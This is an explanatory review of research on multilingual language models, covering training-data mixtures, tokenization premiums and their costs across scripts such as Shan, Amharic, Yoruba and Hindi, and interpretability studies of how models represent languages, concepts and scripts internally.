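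Foroutan and colleagues argue that adding languages does not in itself harm performance. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When those languages had the same relative shares as on the web, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When smaller languages had a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400. The researchers attribute the harm to limited model capacity and the poor quality of much of the text in small languages.

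The two studies are compatible because they gave added languages different shares of the training text. On the web, the last few hundred languages have so little text that adding them hardly changes what the model trains on. ATLAS gave every language an equal share, so each new one significantly reduced the share left for the others. A developer can probably add hundreds of languages with almost no loss in English performance, but only by giving most of them very little text, and then the model won't learn them well.

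*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) found the curse of multilinguality even in models that read text as images instead of tokens. With the amount of text per language held constant, adding languages lowered scores for the original four languages on all five benchmarks, though using a larger model more than made up for the loss. Adding languages in a script already in the training data lowered scores as much as adding languages in new scripts. This fits the explanation that a common script helps by letting languages share tokens, since these models have no tokens to share, so it doesn't necessarily contradict ATLAS.

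### Does a lower loss mean a more useful model?

Nearly all of these results measure loss on held-out text (text kept out of training), but users care about whether a model can answer questions and follow instructions. To check how closely loss tracks performance on tasks, Cao and colleagues trained 1.46-billion-parameter models on different mixtures and tested them on common sense, story endings and what pronouns refer to. Within each test and language, loss explained an average of 93% of the variation in accuracy, with a low of 68% for pronouns in Japanese.

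These were simple multiple-choice tests, and the link between loss and performance is weaker on other tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, 2025) reviewed earlier experiments and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss in only 39% of cases. Dag and colleagues also saw mixed results. Extra experts improved grammar scores more with 200 languages than with 12, as expected from the loss, but the gains on common sense and story endings were smaller with 200.

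*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. This doesn't cover comparisons between language mixtures, because the data differs. Cao and colleagues found that the best mixture for average loss in ten languages was 26% English, while the best for average accuracy on a common-sense test in five of them was 96% English. However, the 96% mixture scored 35.6% on that test, compared with 34.3% for a mixture with equal shares of each language, so this is weak evidence for training almost entirely in English.

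Translation is probably one of the abilities that average loss predicts poorly. Since small models learn most of their translation ability from a tiny share of their training text, they could lose it with hardly any change in average loss on ordinary text.

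## Why does the same text cost more in some scripts?

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, and they also measure in tokens how much text a model can handle at once. The same sentence can take several times as many tokens in one language as in another, so people who use some languages pay more for the same text and can fit less of it within the model's limit.

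### From bytes to tokens

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a method of compressing data. A program starts with text cut into very small units and counts how often each pair of neighbouring units appears. It merges the most common pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

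Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate this with a string of 16 characters, in which the underscore stands for a space:

| Merge | Result | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | `s h e _ s h a k e s _ s h o e s` | 16 |
| s + h | `sh e _ sh a k e s _ sh o e s` | 13 |
| _ + sh | `sh e _sh a k e s _sh o e s` | 11 |
| e + s | `sh e _sh a k es _sh o es` | 9 |

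No pair now occurs more than once, so the program stops. The tokenizer later splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

Many tokenizers start from bytes instead of letters. A vocabulary that includes all 256 bytes can represent any text in any script. But words start out with different numbers of bytes:

| Word for "tiger" | Script | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | Latin | 5 | 5 |
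| тигр | Cyrillic | 4 | 8 |
| बाघ | Devanagari | 3 | 9 |

Turning "tiger" into a single token takes four merges, and some of them, such as "e" with "r", are useful in thousands of other English words. All three characters in बाघ begin with the same two bytes, 224 and 164, so a program that sees some Hindi will probably merge those early. It then needs three more merges to form the characters and two to join them. These merges compete for places in the vocabulary with pairs from English, which are far more common in most training text. If the vocabulary fills up first, the Hindi word stays in fragments, some of which may be smaller than a character.

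Churchill and Skiena counted the characters that appear whole in OpenAI's vocabularies. GPT-2's vocabulary (2019) had only 195 three-byte characters, while GPT-4o's (2024) had 4,561. A character missing from the vocabulary takes at least two tokens.

### What a premium of 4 means

The tokenization premium is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number its English version needs:

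premium = tokens in the language / tokens in English

If a language has a premium of 4, a report that takes 10,000 tokens in English takes 40,000 in translation. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) lists GPT-4o's price in May 2026 as $2.50 per million input tokens, so processing the report costs 2.5 cents in English and 10 cents in translation. A model that can handle 128,000 tokens at once can fit twelve reports of this length in English but only three in the other language. Models also write one token at a time, so a reply with the same content takes about four times as long.

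A high premium makes training more expensive too. Developers normally cut training text into passages of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens means twice as many passages and roughly twice the cost. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate that the cost would quadruple, because a model compares each token with the earlier ones in the same passage. That is probably too high, because fixed-length passages don't get longer when the number of tokens doubles.

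### How large are the premiums?

Churchill and Skiena measured premiums on 997 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences that people translated from English into about 200 languages. The table shows the results for three generations of OpenAI's tokenizers.

| Language | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 4.60 | 2.47 | 1.50 |
| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 1.59 |
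| Bengali | 9.70 | 5.89 | 1.72 |
| Armenian | 10.04 | 10.02 | 1.80 |
| Telugu | 13.18 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Shan | 19.09 | 15.33 | 8.10 |

Shan is a language of Myanmar, written in a form of the Burmese script. Its 19-fold premium is about what we would expect if the merges didn't help it at all. Shan needs 3.94 times as many bytes as English for the same content, according to a figure cited in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025). GPT-2's tokenizer averages 4.74 bytes of English per token, so if every byte of Shan became a separate token, the premium would be 3.94 × 4.74, or 18.7. GPT-4o's tokenizer does better, but still averages only about 2.4 bytes of Shan per token, which is less than one character.

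Some very low premiums are misleading. Churchill and Skiena report that Google's T5 tokenizer needs only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English. This tokenizer doesn't work with bytes, and it replaces characters it can't represent with a marker for unknown text. One marker can stand for a long stretch of Chinese, which makes the token count low but loses the text. Churchill and Skiena suggest that the vocabulary has many Chinese characters, but by their own count it has only ten characters of three bytes.

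Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured the premium for 19 African languages with 11 tokenizers. With o200k, the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, the average premium was 1.76 for the 16 languages in Latin script and 7.08 for Amharic and Tigrinya, which use the Ethiopic script. The premium was 8.92 for text in N'Ko, a West African alphabet. That text is in a Manding language close to Bambara, which has a premium of only 1.98 in Latin script. N'Ko letters take only two bytes each, so the premium is probably high mainly because the vocabulary has very few tokens for them.

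However, Somide divides tokens per word in each language by tokens per word in English. This overstates the cost of languages that use few, long words and understates the cost of those that use many short ones. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, instead counted all the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in 31 languages and with seven tokenizers released in 2023 and 2024. The two sets of results for o200k differ much as we would expect:

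| Language | Somide, tokens per word | Câmara, tokens for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 3.14 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.88 | 1.47 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 6.76 |

A Yoruba speaker pays about twice as much as a Zulu speaker for the same document, even though Zulu costs more per word. A Zulu word often expresses what takes several words in English, so a Zulu text has fewer words. Some of the difference may also come from the texts, since one is a legal declaration and the other is a set of general sentences. Câmara runs a company that is developing its own tokenizer, but the tokenizers in the study are public and anyone can repeat the counts.

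### Why Yoruba is expensive

Yoruba uses the Latin script, yet in Câmara's measurements it takes about twice as many tokens as Hindi with o200k. Roy and colleagues found something similar with the same tokenizer in 120 short texts for people learning to program. Yoruba had a premium of 2.37, compared with 2.09 for Tamil, 1.72 for Hindi and 1.56 for Bengali. The Yoruba texts were machine-translated and not fully checked, so the exact figure is uncertain.

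Yoruba marks tones with accents and some sounds with a dot below the letter. Unicode has a code point for ẹ but none for ẹ́, so a computer stores the accent separately, and the letter takes five bytes. Vietnamese also stacks marks on its vowels, but Unicode has a code point for every combination it uses. There is also much more Vietnamese text, so its letters and words are more likely to be in a tokenizer's vocabulary.

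The way a file stores accents can also affect the result. The same OpenAI tokenizer gives Vietnamese a premium of 1.50 on FLORES-200 but 3.56 on the Declaration, probably because the Declaration's Vietnamese file stores many letters and accents separately. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 tokenizer joins them first, and its premium for the same file is 1.47.

### A fault that looks like a shortage of data

Before byte-pair encoding begins, a step called pre-tokenization normally cuts the text into pieces, usually words. The program then merges pairs only within a piece, which prevents tokens such as "the cat" that run across two words. As a result, a text always has at least as many tokens as pieces.

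GPT-2's tokenizer treats a run of Unicode letters as a word, and many later tokenizers use the same rule. It works badly for abugidas, the scripts used for Hindi, Tamil, Thai and many other Asian languages. In these scripts, each consonant letter comes with a built-in vowel, and a writer adds a sign to change it. Unicode classifies most of these signs as marks, not letters. In the Hindi word बाघ, the middle character is a vowel sign, so the rule cuts the word into three pieces. The word will take at least three tokens even if the tokenizer is trained only on Hindi.

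Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, found the fault in their own tokenizer for English and Nepali. It used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word, and they assumed it had seen too little Nepali. They twice added more, but the figure didn't change. After finding the cause, they tested it by raising Nepali's share of the tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95%. The number of tokens per word changed by 1.7% with the letters-only rule and by 33.9% with a rule that counts marks as part of a word.

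A developer could spend years collecting Nepali text without lowering the token count. The mistake is easy to make because Nepali has little text and more data is the usual remedy.

Regmi and colleagues then trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this rule. They gave each a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and trained it on half English text and half text in the other language.

| Language | Tokens per word, letters only | Tokens per word, letters and marks |
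|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| Bengali | 4.73 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.85 | 1.77 |
| Malayalam | 7.48 | 2.11 |

The fix increased the number of tokens for English by about 2%, because whole Nepali or Tamil words replaced some English ones in the vocabulary. The gains would be smaller in a tokenizer for dozens of languages, which would have much less room for each.

The rule produced more pieces in all 17 abugida languages that Regmi and colleagues checked, from 1.47 times as many in Tibetan to 9.02 times as many in Thai. It had almost no effect on ordinary Arabic and Hebrew, but it produced more than six times as many pieces in both when the text included vowel marks, as scripture and children's books often do. The rule should also split Yoruba words at accents stored as separate characters, though the researchers didn't test this.

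OpenAI has used the better rule since GPT-4o, which probably explains part of the improvement for Hindi and Bengali. Many other developers still use the letters-only rule. Regmi and colleagues looked at the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found letters-only rules in 63.3% of those they could classify. Many of these models may only process English, and some use a milder version of the rule. Llama 3's version allows a piece to begin with a mark, so it makes fewer cuts and needs 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, compared with 10.97 for GPT-2.

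### Larger vocabularies and fairer ones

A larger vocabulary can lower premiums. Meta increased its vocabulary from 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 to about 200,000 in Llama 4, and Somide found that the average premium for the two Ethiopic-script languages fell from 9.26 to 3.24. The premium for African languages in Latin script fell much less, from 2.22 to 2.00. For Google's Gemma 4, which has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, the Ethiopic premium was 2.65.

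But a larger vocabulary helps a language only if the extra tokens cover it. Gemma 4's premium for N'Ko is still 8.73, while Qwen 3, with a vocabulary of only 152,000 tokens, has a premium of 5.96. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows the same thing with the Ukrainian word for "responsibility". Llama 3.3 splits it into four tokens, mostly recognisable parts of the word, while Qwen 3 splits it into nine despite its larger vocabulary.

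Arnett and colleagues tested whether giving every language the same amount of training text and the same vocabulary size would remove the differences. They trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages, and found that some languages still needed far more tokens than others for the same content. Giving every language a larger vocabulary lowered the token counts but didn't significantly reduce the variation between languages. Choosing a different vocabulary size for each language reduced the variance by about 85%. Letting tokens run across spaces also helped, since languages differ in how many spaces they use. However, each tokenizer served only one language, while a multilingual model would have to fit all the vocabularies together.

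*MoTo* (2026) describes a system with a separate small tokenizer for each of 21 languages. It combines their vocabularies and processes each text with the tokenizer for its language. Compared with a single shared tokenizer, this lowered token counts in all 20 languages other than English. Models with about a billion parameters also did better on multilingual tests and no worse in English. The system has to identify a text's language before tokenizing it, which could be awkward for people who mix languages in a sentence.

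A seemingly simpler fix, giving small languages a larger share of the text that trains a shared tokenizer, can make a model worse at those languages. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, compared 54 tokenizers by training a 1.27-billion-parameter model with each. They measured the loss in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer cuts the text. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text increased the loss for that language in all 31 cases. But giving the largest shares to the languages with the least text also increased the loss for most of them. Tamil received the largest share, and its loss rose by 0.267 bits per byte, more than any other language's.

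The researchers suspect that the model saw too little Tamil to learn what all the new Tamil tokens meant. When they trained on a larger collection without repeating any text, the increase for Tamil was about half as large. They recommend that developers start with the same mix of languages in the tokenizer's training text as in the model's. A developer who wants more Tamil tokens probably also needs to train the model on more Tamil text.

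### Adding tokens later, or using bytes

Changing a finished model's tokenizer is difficult because the model has learned a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Churchill and Skiena tried adding tokens to Llama 3.2 1B without further training. For each character in 12 languages that the vocabulary lacked, they created a token and gave it the average embedding of the tokens that had previously represented the character. They compared the model's final internal representation of each sentence before and after the change, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.98 for traditional Chinese, 0.87 for Hindi, 0.76 for Shan and 0.62 for Amharic.

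This is a promising start for repairs that take little compute, but the researchers didn't test whether the model could still answer questions. Writing is also a problem, because the model would split its probability between the new token and the first of the old fragments, and might choose a wrong character as a result. The researchers suggest that developers could use the new tokens only for reading.

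A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary and reads each byte separately. Premiums then depend only on the number of bytes, so Shan's would be 3.94 and Burmese's 3.51. These are much lower than the premiums of the worst tokenizers, but mostly because English sequences become longer. An English text that now takes 1,000 tokens would take nearly 5,000 bytes. For Hindi and Bengali, whose premiums are already below 2 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, reading single bytes would make the text longer even relative to English.

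Researchers have therefore looked for better ways to encode or group the bytes. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) proposes switching between UTF-8 and UTF-16, a format that would store बाघ in six bytes instead of nine. *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same data. The design that did best on tests of reasoning about meaning used short codes for meaningful parts of words, such as stems and endings, but it needed more computing power. The Byte Latent Transformer, which learns to group bytes as it reads, did worse on tasks than the other designs. Lee and colleagues think it may need more text than small languages have.

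### Does a high premium make the answers worse?

Languages with high premiums often get worse answers, but they also tend to have little training text, and either could be the cause. Lundin and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages and compared accuracy with the number of tokens per word. They had token counts for ten models and questions on five subjects, and in all 50 combinations accuracy was lower where words took more tokens. After a correction for the number of tests, 12 of the 50 results were statistically significant. In those, each extra token per word went with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. The researchers say they can't separate the tokenizer's effect from that of scarce data.

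Somide found practically no correlation (0.04) between premiums and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages. GPT-4o answered 59% of questions correctly in Amharic, with a premium of 7.36, but only 37% in Wolof, with a premium of 1.52. This doesn't really contradict Lundin and colleagues, since none of their GPT-4o results was significant after the correction. Ten of their 12 significant results came from four fairly small models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4. Strong models may handle fragmented words better, or they may have been trained on more text in these languages.

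Experiments that change only the tokenizer are better evidence. Regmi and colleagues trained two models with 268 million parameters on 4 billion tokens each, one using the old tokenizer rule for vowel signs and the other a corrected rule. The model with the corrected rule had a 4.4% lower loss on new Nepali text. But its tokens were longer, so the same number covered much more text. A third model, trained with the old rule on 6.36 billion tokens to cover the same text, closed about 86% of the gap. The remaining difference is too small to rely on because they trained each model only once.

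Meister and colleagues reached a similar result with many more tokenizers. Models whose tokenizers used fewer tokens for a language usually predicted that language better. But when they adjusted for how much text each model was trained on, the relationship was statistically significant in only one of four versions of the analysis. Other tokenizer properties still mattered, and they varied by language.

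A high premium seems to make a model worse if the developer trains it on a fixed number of tokens, mainly because those tokens then cover less text. There is little evidence that splitting words into fragments does much further harm, although these experiments used small models and mostly measured loss, not the quality of answers. Users can also get worse answers when a long document no longer fits in the model's context. A better tokenizer would make Amharic much cheaper to use, but it would probably do little for Wolof, which already has a low premium and mainly lacks training text.

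## What happens inside the model between languages and scripts?

A tokenizer splits पानी and "pani" into entirely different tokens, as it does "noon" and "mediodía". The model can turn one word in each pair into the other, so it must connect them somewhere between reading a text and writing an answer. Researchers disagree about how it does this. Some think it works through English, in effect translating other languages into English and then translating its answer back. Others think it works with concepts that belong to no particular language. Still others find clear traces of each language in every part of the model, and doubt that any part is language-free.

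### Three ways to look inside

A language model passes each token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, through a stack of layers. Small models may have a dozen layers and large ones eighty or more. Each layer calculates an adjustment from the vectors of this token and the earlier ones, then adds it:

vector after layer j = vector after layer j−1 + adjustment from layer j

After the last layer, the model compares the latest token's vector with a stored vector for every entry in the vocabulary. The better the match, the more probable that entry is as the next token:

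p(t) = exp(uₜ · h) / Σ exp(uᵥ · h)

Here h is the final vector and uₜ is the stored vector for token t. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary.

The logit lens applies this last step early. A vector has the same length in every layer, so researchers can take it from a middle layer and calculate which token the model would predict if it stopped there. This requires no extra training, but the model never learned to make its middle vectors readable this way.

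Another method breaks a vector into parts. Researchers train a separate program, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's vectors by adding together a few entries, called sparse features, from a large dictionary. A dictionary may hold 65,000 features, with only a hundred or so active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic, a grammatical form or a language. If a French sentence and its Arabic translation activate the same features, the model probably represents them similarly.

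Both methods are observational, so they can show that a vector contains some information but not that the information affects the output. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a vector from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. If the copy turns a Chinese answer into an Italian one, the vector must help determine the language. Researchers can also add or remove individual features, or steer the model by adding the same vector in every run.

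### Does the model work through English?

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, which trained mostly on English. They gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur". The correct continuation was 花, or "flower". In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the first 40 layers favoured no particular word. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. The pattern was similar when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, which involves no translation.

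Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model was working with concepts, and that these lie closer to English words because the model had seen so much English. They preferred this explanation to translation by way of English, which is what the result looks like, because the logit lens detects only the part of a vector that matches tokens in the vocabulary, and that part was small in the middle layers.

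A toy example with two numbers per vector shows how this could happen. The first number stands for the idea of a flower and the second for the language, negative for English and positive for Chinese. If the stored vector for "flower" is (2, −1) and the one for 花 is (1, 1), the English word has the stronger link to the idea.

| Vector in the model | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 |
|---|---|---|
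| Middle layer: (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Late layer: (2, 2) | 2 | 4 |

If these were the only two tokens, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 88% in the middle layer. But the language number in that layer is zero, so the vector is no more English than Chinese.

The lens also finds more English in some models than in others. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, repeated the word-translation test without English as a source or target. English words remained fairly probable through many layers of Llama 2, but were less probable in Aya 23, a model built to be multilingual, and least probable in Apertus. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LinguaMap*, found a strong lean towards English in the middle layers of Qwen 3 32B but none in Bloom 7.1B. However, Bloom answered less than 1% of the mathematics problems correctly, so its balance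 between languages is not necessarily a sign of better multilingual processing.

A model can process English input partly in another language. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) tested an audio model using only English prompts and clips, and found that 38.5% of the leading words read from its middle layers were Chinese, compared with 52.6% in English. The Chinese word for music came first on 30% of music clips but only 6% of other clips, so its appearance was related to what the clip contained. These results are hard to explain if the model simply translates everything into English.

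Bayazit and colleagues also compared the ordinary logit lens with two other methods on the same vectors, using exam questions in ten languages other than English. One method, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer before making the prediction. The other, a geometric method, learns what vectors for each language typically look like, then calculates which language a new vector most resembles. The ordinary lens gave English a high probability in the later-middle layers of models such as Llama 3.1, but the other two methods favoured the language of the question.

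Each of the three methods may bias the result. The ordinary lens uses an output step designed for the last layer. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it could hide a real detour through English, which is why Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it. The geometric method learns from texts in each language, so it may mostly detect which language the model has just read. Bayazit and colleagues couldn't tell which method was most accurate, and they didn't test this by intervening in the models.

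The logit lens results therefore don't show that models translate into English internally. But the lens finds less English in some of the more multilingual models, which suggests that training mostly on English brings a model's concepts closer to English words.

### Concepts shared between languages

Activation patching provides stronger evidence about concepts. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 2 7B on two word-translation prompts. One asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's vector from the first run into the second, trying each of the 32 layers in turn.

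| Layer of the copy | Most likely output | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–11) | 柠檬 | lemon | Chinese |
| Middle (about 12–16) | limone | lemon | Italian |
| Late (from about 17) | libro | book | Italian |

Copying activations in the middle layers changed the output language but not the concept. Those layers apparently already encoded the output language but not yet the word to translate. So the model represents language and concept at least partly separately.

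This could still happen if the model had a different representation of "book" for each language and a separate procedure for every pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for "book" from five prompts with different input and output languages, then replaced the vector for "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt with that average. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a useless blend. Instead, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than it did with a vector from a single language pair. Averaging over different prompts for the same language pair gave no such improvement. Mixing languages also helped in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23.

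They tested only simple concepts, mostly things one could draw, and the results might not extend to words without close equivalents in other languages. A failed test would also be hard to interpret. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), which uses a similar method, points out that success requires both that different languages represent a concept alike and that the output language has a good connection to that shared representation. A model might therefore fail in a small language because it can't write a word that it understands.

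The averaging test also can't rule out that the shared concepts are based on English, because averaging would work just as well if the model turned every word for "book" into the same English-like representation. A better test is whether shared concepts appear in a model that has never learned English.

For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, first released in November 2025, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained several 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, depending on the model. They trained another model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features reproduce the adjustments that layers make, so researchers can trace how a feature in one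 layer affects later ones.

They gave every feature a score for how evenly it was active across the languages:

score = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log(number of languages)

Here pₗ is language l's share of the text passages that activate the feature. With five languages, the score is 0 for a feature that responds to only one language, 0.43 for one that responds equally to two, and 1 for one that responds equally to all five. The average score was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again near the end. The model without English followed the same curve.

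So a model can develop shared features without English to organise them. English still had some influence when it was present, since the overlap between its features and those of the other languages grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training text rose. The models were very small by current standards, but the researchers found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 1B. In even smaller, four-layer models, the rise and fall disappeared.

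How much a model shares between languages depends on its training data. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compared models' internal activity on matching English and Mandarin sentences. It found almost no sharing beyond chance in GPT-2 and more in multilingual Llama and Qwen models. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English, so it had little opportunity to learn Mandarin concepts.

If languages share concepts, that could also help explain why a model trained to refuse harmful requests in English sometimes refuses them in other languages.

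### Traces of language in every layer

A model can share concepts across languages and still encode which language its input is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, argue that these features are represented everywhere in the model. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each sentence and compared this with the average for each language. Even in layer 8 of 16, where language-free concepts should be easiest to find, at least 98% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language.

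They then trained a simple classifier to identify about 200 languages from the vectors. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of a language's sentences it finds with how often its labels are right, fell only from 0.91 in the first layer to 0.88 in the middle and last layers.

This contradicts the claim that middle layers contain no information about language, but not the claim that they contain shared concepts. Dumas and colleagues describe a vector as a possible sum of two parts:

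vector = concept part + language part

A classifier can detect the language part of a vector in every layer, while averaging vectors across languages preserves the concept part and weakens the rest. Each vector in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for both parts. Martins and Dunn say their results don't rule out language-free concepts.

Their method may also exaggerate the differences between languages. They standardised the vectors in each layer, which normally removes whatever all the sentences have in common. Tamo and colleagues compared prompts in English and five other languages without this step, and found that the prompts' vectors were most alike in the middle layers. A successful classifier also shows only that the vectors contain information about the language. The model needs some record of the language to reply in it, but it may not use that record in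 every layer.

### When does the model settle on a language?

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to study how Google's Gemma 3 4B translates whole sentences. They looked for sentences that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the vector of the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one. They also tried vectors from good translations of unrelated sentences, which could supply a language but not the right content.

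When the good translation was in English, copying vectors had almost no effect before layer 15 of 34. Copying at layer 16 switched most outputs into English, and vectors from unrelated sentences worked just as well. At layer 17, the content began to transfer too. The clearest evidence came from a reading test with four possible answers, where copying from a run with the correct answer gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Vectors from unrelated questions never did much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

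The choice between closely related languages came much later. Copying from a run whose target was one of two similar languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, had no effect until about layer 24, and even then switched at most 12% of outputs. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with English first, then the content, then the exact language.

They interpret the first stage as an English default. But Dumas and colleagues switched an answer from Chinese to Italian at a similar depth, so the early switch may be available for any common language in Latin script, not just English. The experiment also changed only one vector at a time, so the model may make some of these choices earlier and store them with other tokens.

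The results are also a reason for caution about sparse features, which can describe a difference between languages well without controlling it at that point in the text. Copying the whole vector switched 76–97% of outputs into English. Adding the features linked to English and removing those linked to the other language left the share of English outputs at 0–5%, no higher than with no change. For closely related languages, a set of 50 features accounted for more than 90% of the difference between the vectors, but changing the relevant ones had no effect on the output.

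Other features do seem to have an effect. Harrasse and colleagues found a small number of features near the end of their models that were active on at least half the tokens of a particular language. When they switched off the features for one language and added those for another, the right word in the second language moved up the ranking of likely next tokens, but usually needed further changes to reach the top.

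Tamo and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B often answered in the wrong language when the instructions were in English and the question was in another language. On one test of general knowledge, it got 60.5% of the answers right but kept to the intended language only 8% of the time. Training only the last few layers, which contain 3–5% of the parameters, raised that 8% to over 98% without reducing accuracy. Training the whole model worked no better. This shows that late layers can control the output language, though the fault may have started in earlier layers.

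### The same sentence in two scripts

Comparisons between languages always involve some difference in meaning. Researchers can avoid this problem with Serbian, whose speakers use both the Latin and Cyrillic scripts. A program can convert one script to the other almost letter by letter, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words and grammar but different tokens.

For *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) wrote 30 sets of three short English sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate translated them into Cyrillic Serbian, and a program produced the Latin versions, for a total of 270 sentences including the English. Karne ran all of them through five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and used sparse autoencoders to list the features active at the last token in three or four layers of each model.

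The measure of overlap was Jaccard similarity:

J = features active in both sentences / features active in at least one

If each of two sentences activates 100 features and they have 73 in common, J is 73/127, or about 0.58. These are the averages across all models and layers:

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Same paraphrase in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.59 |
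| Original in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

The overlap was much larger for the same sentence than for unrelated sentences, but the score for the same sentence is less impressive given how much unrelated sentences shared. With 100 features per sentence, their overlap of 0.28 would mean about 44 features in common. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts also overlapped more than Serbian and English ones, which suggests that the models treat the two scripts as one language.

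Karne also reports that changing the script altered the features less than paraphrasing the sentence did. That is true on average, but not for the smallest models. In the table below, the paraphrase column averages the Latin and Cyrillic results.

| Parameters | Same sentence, two scripts | Paraphrase, same script | Unrelated, two scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
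| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The smallest model barely distinguished the same sentence in another script from an unrelated sentence. The difference was more than five times as large in the largest model. Larger models seem to depend less on the script and more on the exact wording.

The overlap is unlikely to come entirely from the models memorising texts that websites publish in both scripts. Karne argues that a sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other would rarely appear together in training data, yet such pairs still scored 0.47.

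The study is small, and Serbian is a favourable case because both its scripts are in everyday use and have a fixed correspondence. Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling, so its overlap with Devanagari might be lower. The evidence is also observational, since Karne did not change any features to test whether the models rely on them. Qian and Scherrer's results are a reason not to assume that they do.

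### How a model chooses a script

If a model represents both versions of a sentence in much the same way, it must still produce the right script. Latin letters seem to have a special role in this. The survey *Scripts Through Time* (2026) describes earlier work that found "latent romanization", in which the middle and later layers of English-centred models contain words in Latin letters before the model writes them in another script.

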